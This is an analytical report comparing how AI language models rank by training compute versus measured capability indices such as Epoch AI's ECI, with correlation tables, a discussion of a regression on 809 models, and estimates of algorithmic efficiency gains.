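A single capability score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this by computing rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks (its page gives both 15 and 17 as the number of benchmarks). The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

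Individual benchmarks correlated with the ECI itself at a median of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Part of this is built in, because every one of these benchmarks is an input to the index. A rough calculation gives an idea of how large that part is. If 15 tests all correlate with each other at 0.73, each one's correlation with their plain average is

√((1 + 14 × 0.73) / 15) ≈ 0.86

Agreement among the benchmarks accounts for nearly all of the 0.90, so the correlation adds little independent support for the index. The formula is only approximate here, because the ECI is not a plain average and the formula applies to ordinary rather than rank correlations.

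A wide range of release dates also inflates these correlations. METR's time-horizon results in this comparison run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Models are harder to order when a benchmark has results only for recent ones. For models released within the same six months, 0.73 is probably too high.

Ho and colleagues have better evidence. They compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons, which the ECI did not use as an input at its launch. The scores explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Epoch AI has since added METR's results to the index, so they are no longer an independent check.

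The exceptions differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Ho and colleagues' fit predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives each model four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, which a single scale of difficulty cannot accommodate.

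*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a different objection, about the size of the gaps between scores. It compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the spacing of the scale, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not mean the same as a rise from 150 to 160. This matters for claims about the speed of progress, but much less for ranks, since stretching a scale leaves the order on it unchanged.

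### Another index, another leader

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that avoids the linking problem by running every model on its full suite of tests. In February 2026 this cost $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. However, the suite must change as tests become too easy to distinguish between models. It had ten tests in February, and Artificial Analysis lists nine in version 5.0.1. Only three of those nine closely resemble tests in the ECI.

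The two indices differ on which model led in February. Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 4.6 first. The September 2026 edition of the ECI gives Opus 4.6 a score of 155.0, below GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) and negligibly below GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1). GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day as Opus 4.6, and Artificial Analysis had not finished testing it, so the indices differ partly because they had not covered the same models.

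The choice of tests can also change the ranking. On CritPt, a physics benchmark, Claude Opus 5 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. On the ECI, however, Opus 5 is half a point above Sol and 2.7 points above Terra. Artificial Analysis includes a version of CritPt in its index, but Epoch AI doesn't include it in the ECI. Models can also tie for first place in a single index, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did on 9 September 2026 in Artificial Analysis (2026).

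### Errors that look like disagreement with compute

When a model ranks higher on capability than on compute, its developer may have used better methods, or the capability score may be wrong. The most troubling source of error is optimizing for benchmarks, because it may favor one kind of model. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FAQ* warned only that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which leads the index to overestimate some models. By November, Epoch AI had added that there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, but it did not present that evidence. If this is right, open-weight models with modest compute are less capable than their scores suggest. Selective reporting also inflates scores, but its effect is limited because only 14 of the 59 benchmarks rely on scores reported by developers.

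Reasoning effort and tools can change a model's score substantially. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 57 points at maximum effort and 43 at low effort. The 14-point difference is more than twice Astra's six-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' index in September, although the figures may come from different editions of the index. Epoch AI uses each model's best result on each benchmark. A high score at maximum effort shows real capability, but it partly reflects inference compute, which a training-compute flag leaves out. A disagreement between the flag and the ranking is an artifact of testing only if testers ran one model at full effort and its rival at a lower setting, or gave one of them better tools. Less obvious differences in setup also affect results. Anthropic claimed 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while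 Epoch AI got an average of 55 percent over 16 runs and attributed the gap to evaluation settings.

Saturation can hide the benefit of a larger training run if both models score close to 100 percent on most of their tests. When nearly every model fails a new test, the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the test's difficulty. The first model to do well on it may then be rated too highly until others catch up.

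Coverage errors are harder to predict. A model from a developer that specializes in code will rank too high if most of its results come from coding tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows this imbalance with separate scores for math, software engineering and cybersecurity. A specialized model can also get a low general ECI despite being excellent in its own field. If its developer used a lot of compute, its compute and ECI rankings will disagree, and both may be correct, because the index measures breadth.

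Some models are missing from the index. Claude Mythos Preview (Early) has a cybersecurity ECI but no general one, because it has too few ordinary test results. Models that a developer keeps for internal use are unlikely to appear, since outsiders can't test them. Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code for an internal index with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, but its scores are not comparable with the public ones. If the missing models are both the largest and the most capable, a comparison of the compute and capability rankings omits the cases in which they would agree.

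## How closely do the two rankings agree?

Rankings by training compute and by measured capability agree well across several years of models, but much less well among models released within a few months of each other. In Epoch AI's data, the rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship) is about 0.85 for 89 models released between February 2023 and January 2026. It is about 0.55 for the fifteen models released from July 2025 onwards. Nobody outside the developers can check the agreement for the leading models of 2026, because Epoch AI has no compute figures for them.

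### Fifteen models from one release cohort

Epoch AI lists both training compute and ECI scores in the data behind its comparison of open-weight and closed models. The table below uses the edition that covers releases up to 19 May 2026. That edition predates the Bayesian version of the index, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to 4 November 2026. Fifteen models released between 9 July 2025 and 27 January 2026 have both values. The GLM models come from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

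| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Grade | ECI | Interval | ECI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 | 144.4–154.3 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Max | Sep 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 144.9 | 139.8–159.4 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 | 2 |
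| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | Jul 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 139.1 | 136.0–144.6 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | Dec 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | 144.6 | 141.6–150.5 | 9 |
| GLM-4.6 | Sep 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | 141.4 | 133.0–147.0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 | 4 |
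| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 145.6 | 142.4–152.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Sep 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Confident | 145.2 | 141.8–151.6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 3.6 × 10^24 | Confident | 138.9 | 136.1–150.7 | 15 |
| Kimi K2 (September) | Sep 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 141.2 | 138.3–147.4 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 (July) | Jul 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 140.6 | 137.2–147.3 | 13 |

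To get the rank correlation, rank the models once by compute and once by ECI, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and add up the squares:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Across the 15 models, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.55. To calculate it, we square the difference between each model's two ranks and add up the squares, which gives 252.5. For example, Kimi K2.5 is fourth on compute and second on the ECI, so it adds 4 to the sum. Models with the same compute share the average of their ranks.

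Fifteen models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and a rough 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 0.84. The rows also aren't fully independent, since several are successive versions of one model. Keeping only the best-scoring version from each of the eight model lines lowers the correlation to 0.48.

Much of the agreement comes from the three models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI grades all three compute figures "Speculative". Without these models, the correlation falls to 0.34. The other twelve models are within a factor of two of each other in compute, yet their scores range from 138.9 to 148.2. Among these twelve, release date predicts the score better than compute does, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Error in the compute figures must explain part of the weak correlation between compute and score, because a "Likely" estimate can be off by a factor of ten and so can't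 reliably order models that differ by a factor of 1.2.

Of the 99 pairs of models in which one used more compute than the other, the model with more compute scores higher in 69.

| Compute gap within the pair | Pairs | Model with more compute scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2-fold | 60 | 37 (62%) |
| 2-fold to 10-fold | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| More than 10-fold | 25 | 24 (96%) |

The one exception in the last row is the pair Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5. Every pair in that row includes Grok 4 or GPT-5, so the 96 percent figure reflects those two models more than tenfold gaps in general.

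A frontier flag depends on which models make the list, not on their order. The five models with the most compute in this cohort are Grok 4, GPT-5, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b. The five with the highest ECI scores are GPT-5, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. Three models are on both lists, while two random lists of five would share one or two. The clearest mismatch is gpt-oss-120b, which ranks fifth on compute and twelfth on capability.

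The two Qwen3-235B models have identical compute figures, so no ranking by training compute can separate them, but their capability scores differ by 6.7 points. Alibaba released them on the same day, one to reason at length before answering and the other to answer directly.

All scores in the table come from the same edition of the index, because scores change between editions. In an older edition by Epoch AI, Grok 4 scores 1.7 points lower and the July version of Kimi K2 scores 5.8 points lower.

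### The leaders with no compute figure

Of the eight highest-scoring models released in these months, only GPT-5 is among the fifteen compared, because Epoch AI has no compute value for the other seven. Five of those score above GPT-5: GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), GPT-5.2 (153.7), Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), Gemini 3 Flash (150.9) and GPT-5 Pro (150.2). The other two, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, score just below it.

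These gaps could easily change the result. If each of the five models ahead of GPT-5 had used as much compute as GPT-5, the rank correlation for the enlarged group of twenty would be 0.76. If they used much less, the correlation would be lower. The 0.55 figure therefore mainly describes open-weight models, plus three closed ones.

For 2026 the comparison breaks down completely. The compute cell is blank for all of the highest-scoring models of that year in this edition:

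- GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) and GPT-5.5 (158.2)
- GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) and GPT-5.4 (156.1)
- Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (156.3)
- Claude Opus 4.7 (156.2) and Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3)
- GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9)
- Muse Spark, from Meta (155.1)

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but gives it no ECI score in this edition.

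### Earlier cohorts agreed better

The same data allow the same calculation for earlier half-years.

| Released | Models | Largest compute ÷ smallest | Rank correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2023 | 13 | 900 | 0.89 | 0.6 to 0.97 |
| Jul–Dec 2023 | 18 | 3,000 | 0.76 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 19 | 600 | 0.76 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 14 | 700 | 0.58 | 0.0 to 0.9 |
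| Jan–Jun 2025 | 10 | 170 | 0.36 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Jul 2025–Jan 2026 | 15 | 170 | 0.55 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| All six cohorts | 89 | 400,000 | 0.85 | – |

No single step in this decline is statistically firm, because the intervals overlap, but the first and last years still look different. In early 2023 the compute ranking nearly matched the capability ranking. GPT-4 was first in both, and Cerebras-GPT-13B, a small model from a chip company, was last in both.

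In the first half of 2025, GPT-4.5 (3.8 × 10^26 FLOP) and Grok 3 (3.5 × 10^26) had the two largest training runs. GPT-4.5 scored 137.7 and Grok 3 scored 139.2. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that used about a hundredth as much compute as either, scored 139.9.

The correlation for all 89 models is high partly because later models used both more compute and better methods, so some of the improvement that tracks compute came from the methods. The wide range of model sizes in the earlier cohorts also raises the correlation, since hardly any method could make a model trained with 10^22 FLOP outscore GPT-4.

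### Within one family, more compute does mean a higher score

Meta trained the three sizes of Llama 3.1 with similar methods and released them all on 23 July 2024, so they come close to a controlled comparison.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.2 × 10^24 | 115.5 | 104.6–121.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 125.5 | 122.5–130.6 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.1 | 126.5–133.6 |

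Across the family, each tenfold increase in compute adds about nine ECI points. The rate is about 12 points per tenfold increase from the smallest model to the middle one, and about 5 from the middle one to the largest. The first rate is especially uncertain because the 8B model has a wide interval.

Meta's first LLaMA family follows the same order, with scores of 95.6, 99.6, 106.6 and 109.3 for its four sizes. The one exception in Llama 2 is the 34B version, which scored 104.3, slightly below the 13B version's 105.3, though their intervals overlap.

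Ho and colleagues estimated the slope of capability on compute separately for the three Llama generations. On their original scale, the slopes were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. They left out distilled models, which learn from another model's output, because the compute for the final training run doesn't include the compute used to train that other model. Capability rises with compute in all three generations, but the slopes differ enough that one generation's slope is not a reliable guide to another's.

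Twelve of the fifteen models in the recent cohort lie within a factor of 1.9 on compute. Using the Llama 3.1 slope as a rough guide, that gap should be worth less than three ECI points, but their scores differ by up to nine.

### Tests on single benchmarks

Scores on individual tests show a similar pattern. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain plotted test scores against Epoch AI's compute estimates. On GPQA Diamond, most models below 10^24 FLOP did little better than random guessing, and some did worse because they failed to follow the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, it rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

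Individual models can fall far from this trend. In Epoch AI's data for the same chart, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek-V2, released eleven months later, used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 42 percent. The trend would put GPT-4 about 16 points ahead based on compute alone. As Denain notes, newer models tend to do better than older ones on both tests.

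A forum post titled *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares Epoch AI's compute estimates with METR's time horizons. Models trained with ten times as much compute tend to complete tasks about five times as long. The post covers models from several years, so its trend reflects better methods as well as more compute.

### A regression on 809 models

The largest direct test comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Their aim was to find out how much of the difference in scores comes from compute and how much from better methods, whether a developer keeps those methods to itself or the whole field shares them. They fitted this equation:

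ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

Here y is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps rising steadily where a percentage would flatten out near 100. The period effect captures progress shared by the whole field, the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, and the residual is what is left for the individual model.

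Across all 809 models, β is 0.79, so a model that scores 50 percent would score about 69 percent with ten times the compute, if nothing else changed. Dividing any of the other effects by β converts it to an equivalent change in compute. Shared progress between the first period and the last had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Small developers would have needed about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same results, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek.

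The residuals, which are the differences in compute efficiency left after removing developer and period effects, matter most for a ranking. They describe differences between models from the same company and the same period. Among models from the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of these residuals used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile.

Mertens and colleagues then used a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores among the factors. This method adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

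| Sample | Models | Variation explained by all factors | Part due to compute | Gain in log-odds per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 53% | 32% | 0.79 |
| Major developers | 122 | 64% | 45% | 0.89 |
| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 68% | 24–51% | 1.10 |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 61% | 17–44% | 0.47 |

The ranges in the last two rows come from subtracting the smallest and largest contributions that Mertens and colleagues report for the other factors. The last row is the closest to a comparison of frontier models. In that row, a tenfold increase in compute brought less than half as much improvement as it did among the smaller models, and compute explained less than half of the variation.

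The paper's abstract gives a very different figure, that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier. This figure is about the level that the best model of each period reached, not how well compute ranks several frontier models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of the score to compute for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Their coefficients reproduce these shares only if one counts compute from about 10^18 FLOP, near the bottom of their data. A higher starting point would give compute a smaller share.

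The change between the two models doesn't depend on the starting point. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. More compute raised them by 2.9, shared progress by 0.7 and the developer effect by 0.3, while the model residual lowered them by 1.3. On these numbers, growth in compute more than accounts for the improvement.

### How the closed models' compute entered

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is the weak point. Mertens and colleagues took the parameter and token counts of 16 closed models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own estimates. Those counts imply that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates about a tenth of that, 3.8 × 10^26, and its mid-2025 list gave only 6.4 × 10^25.

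Keeping their coefficient of 0.79 and replacing only this figure gives a rough idea of how much it matters.

| Source of GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Contribution of compute to the gain of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LifeArchitect.ai | 4 × 10^27 | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 table | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, mid-2025 list | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.5 |

Compute remains the largest contributor in every row, but its share of the improvement drops from over 100 percent to about 60 percent. A full reanalysis would also change the coefficient.

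Mertens and colleagues anticipated this concern and repeated the analysis without the 16 models. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute is again the largest positive contributor, at 1.5. However, they estimate DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10^24. They probably counted all of this mixture-of-experts model's parameters instead of only the active ones. With Epoch AI's figure, compute would contribute about 0.5 of a gain of 1.8. The robustness check therefore offers little support for the claim that scale dominates at the frontier. The higher estimate may also explain why DeepSeek, widely known for training cheaply, comes out as the least efficient of the major developers.

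The study also barely covers the models in today's rankings. Its data end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute those models used to answer. When they included the ten, the overall decomposition stayed the same, but progress at the frontier depended less on scale. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 are all reasoning models, which the main analysis leaves out.

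### Why compute can drive growth and still rank a cohort poorly

Even if compute explained most of the growth in capability since 2023, ranking by compute could still order the models from a single half-year badly, because their compute varies over a narrower range (an effect statisticians call restricted range). Height is a great advantage in basketball, but it is a poor predictor of who is best among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall.

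The efficiency spread in Mertens and colleagues' data makes it possible to work this out. Suppose that each model's capability depends on its compute multiplied by its efficiency, that the two are unrelated, and that both follow a normal distribution on a log10 scale. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a normal distribution are 2.56 standard deviations apart. A 41-fold spread is 1.61 on the log10 scale, so the standard deviation of efficiency is 1.61 / 2.56 = 0.63. If the standard deviation of compute is s, the correlation between compute and capability is

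r = s / √(s² + 0.63²)

In the table below, the compute range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the group.

| Compute range in the group | s | Correlation with capability | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 0.91 | 0.82 | 68% |
| 100-fold | 0.61 | 0.69 | 48% |
| 10-fold | 0.30 | 0.43 | 19% |
| 2-fold | 0.09 | 0.14 | 2% |

Compute has the same effect on capability in every row. Only the spread of compute within the group changes, and this alone reduces the share of variation in capability that compute explains from about two-thirds to almost nothing.

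At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs use 125 times as much compute after three years, while a given model's efficiency advantage or disadvantage stays the same size. A frontier flag, by contrast, selects models with similar compute. In the mid-2025 list, the largest model had 14 times the compute of the tenth-largest, and eight of the ten were within a factor of two of each other.

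The same assumptions give the chance that the model with more compute also scores higher. The difference in efficiency between two models has a standard deviation of 0.63 × √2 = 0.89. If one model has R times the compute of the other, it wins unless the other's efficiency advantage is greater than R:

P = Φ(log10(R) / 0.89)

For R = 10, this is Φ(1.12), or 87 percent. The second column of results below adds differences between developers, using the spread of the ten developer effects in the regression. The third column uses the spread that Mertens and colleagues found on MATH Level 5, where the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 186-fold.

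| Compute advantage | Same developer | Different developers | Same developer, MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 63% | 61% | 59% |
| 3-fold | 70% | 67% | 65% |
| 10-fold | 87% | 82% | 79% |

A coin toss would pick the better model 50 percent of the time, so a twofold advantage in compute is weak evidence that one model is better than another. A tenfold advantage is fairly good evidence, though the model with more compute still isn't the better one about one time in six when the two come from different developers. For a 1.5-fold advantage, the gap between the top-five and top-ten cutoffs in mid-2025, the chance that the model with more compute is better is 58 percent even when both come from the same developer.

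These percentages are rough. The 41-fold spread includes errors in the compute figures and noise in a single benchmark, so real differences in efficiency may be smaller, which would make compute a better guide. But the slope for larger models was only 0.47, so it takes more compute to offset a given difference in method. The observed pairs from 2025 are at least compatible with the calculation. The two rankings agreed on 62 percent of pairs with less than a twofold gap in compute and 96 percent of pairs with more than a tenfold gap.

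*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) offers another way to reconcile the two results. It estimates a capability boundary, a level near the top of what models with a given amount of pretraining compute reach after post-training. This boundary rises steadily with compute, but the scores of models straight after pretraining often don't, and larger models sometimes score below smaller ones. When the analysis breaks test results into several underlying factors, only the first rises clearly with compute. On this account, compute helps predict how good a model could be, but actual models fall short of the boundary by different amounts.

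In Epoch AI's data, the rank correlation between compute and capability fell from 0.83 for models from the first half of 2023, leaving out GPT-4, to 0.36 for models from the first half of 2025, even though the range of compute widened from 24-fold to 170-fold. Restricted range doesn't fully explain this drop, because the wider range should have produced a higher correlation if efficiency varied as much in 2023 as in 2025. The samples are small, but the more likely explanation is that developers' methods have become more different from one another, that compute estimates have become less accurate, or both.

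The tie between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 is also unusual, even allowing for a 41-fold spread, unless the compute estimate for Grok 4 is far too high. With 86 times the compute, Grok 4 should rank above a model from another developer about 96 percent of the time. Kimi K2.5 benefited from six more months of shared progress, but at the pace in Mertens and colleagues' data, that would lower the figure only to about 93 percent.

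## Why can a model trained with less compute outrank one trained with more?

A smaller training run can produce the better model if its developer had better methods and data, put more effort into teaching the model to reason, or trained it on the output of a larger model. The better model may also use more computation when answering. Sometimes the larger run performs worse than expected, or its developer wanted something other than a good general-purpose model. Most real pairs involve several of these causes at once, so multiplying the effects of each cause doesn't give the total.

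### Better methods and data

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training a model to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than it had in 2012.

Effective compute, measured in FLOP, is training compute multiplied by how efficiently a model turns it into performance, relative to a reference method. If a new method needs a third of the reference method's compute to reach a given score, a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A later model can therefore have more effective compute than an earlier one despite using less training compute.

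To measure the yearly saving, Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b covers everything else, mainly algorithms and data. Averaged over the three Llama families, k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score on the original scale, where GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. b rose by 0.297 a year at the capability frontier, excluding distilled models.

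Suppose that a new model has the same capability as one released a year earlier. Then:

k × ln(old compute) = k × ln(new compute) + 0.297

old compute / new compute = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The figure is very uncertain, mostly because estimates of the slope, k, vary. Using only the Llama 2 slope gives 4x a year, using only the Llama 3.1 slope gives 20x, and the intervals range from 1x to 50x. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones gives about 9x.

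Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates, as a best guess, that training as a whole becomes 10x more compute-efficient each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. It also describes Parker Whitfill's serious objection to an earlier, widely cited estimate of 3x a year for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. That estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

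### Catching up is faster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability level falls. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses scores from the Artificial Analysis index and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each of a series of score levels, it fits a line through the models that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model. The median across levels is a 16x reduction in compute per year. A weighted average gives about 60x, but the weights are subjective.

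Followers can catch up faster than leaders advance the frontier because they know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's output. MIRI's results are noisy, with compute savings at individual capability levels ranging from about 2x to 30,000x a year. One critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which he considered inefficient, drove the result. Without them, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. MIRI's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

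Some of this apparent progress reflects differences between developers. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Methods across the field did not become ten times more efficient in a week, so either Anthropic was already training models more efficiently than xAI, or one of the compute estimates is wrong.

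MIRI's full analysis includes a cleaner comparison, between two models from the same company. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and used about a tenth of the compute. The two were very close in capability before post-training, but the newer model was clearly better after post-training, when it reasoned before answering. Better pre-training made up for the difference in compute, and reasoning put the newer model ahead.

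### How much comes from algorithms?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations by training small language models with and without them. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, but the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, the earlier standard design for text, grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one that required longer training runs.

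Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 compute levels and estimate a total compute saving of 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data account for 88 percent of the saving on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, all the innovations together save less than 100x. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10x to 50x at large scale, while Gundlach and colleagues get 77x at 2017 compute levels.

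*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favored large runs, but suggests this may be because developers were scaling up and so found algorithms that work well at scale. If compute had been frozen, they might have found different ones.

These two changes can't explain why Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4, because the whole field had adopted them long before. If anything, methods whose benefit grows with scale should help the larger run more. Better data is a more promising explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it by 1.57x a year, or about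 15x in total.

Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Their test also leaves out synthetic data and post-training. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, reaches a similar conclusion about the industry, but thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

The estimates measure different things, and the higher estimates include more of the causes discussed below. The last column shows the result of applying each rate to the six and a half months between the releases of Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5.

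| Source | What it covers | Saving per year | Saving over 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.57x | 1.3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training innovations since 2012 | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6x | 2.7x |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all of training | 10x | 3.6x |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, including post-training | 16x | 4.6x |
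| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, including post-training | 60x | 10x |

Grok 4 used an estimated 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, so even the fastest rate leaves a gap of about ninefold unexplained. That gap must come from differences between the two developers or from errors in the compute estimates. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists reasons such differences can last, including proprietary data, secret algorithms and innovations that only work with one company's combination of models and hardware. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies widely even among models from the same company, so a ninefold difference is unremarkable.

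### Reasoning training gives more per operation

Post-training is the further training developers give a model after pre-training, and much of it is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

In a 2025 post written with Google DeepMind's *AI Policy Perspectives* newsletter, Epoch AI raises three issues with using training compute as a stand-in for capability. Some kinds of training raise capability more per operation than others, some of the compute used to make a model isn't counted in its training total, and a deployed model's abilities also depend on its tools and on how long it computes. The main example of the first issue is OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built it by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

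| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 at high effort | Expected gain from 10% more pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 48% | 77% | 0.5 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 50% | 95% | 0.7 points |

The last column uses the slopes that Denain found across many models. The actual gains were 29 and 45 points. But part of the gain comes from o1's longer answers, and OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o.

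DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. Those steps used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

The gains from reasoning training depend on a good pre-trained model. Millidge points out that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to get some answers right without it. A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Reasoning training that uses little compute can therefore get much more out of a large pre-training run, but it can't replace that run.

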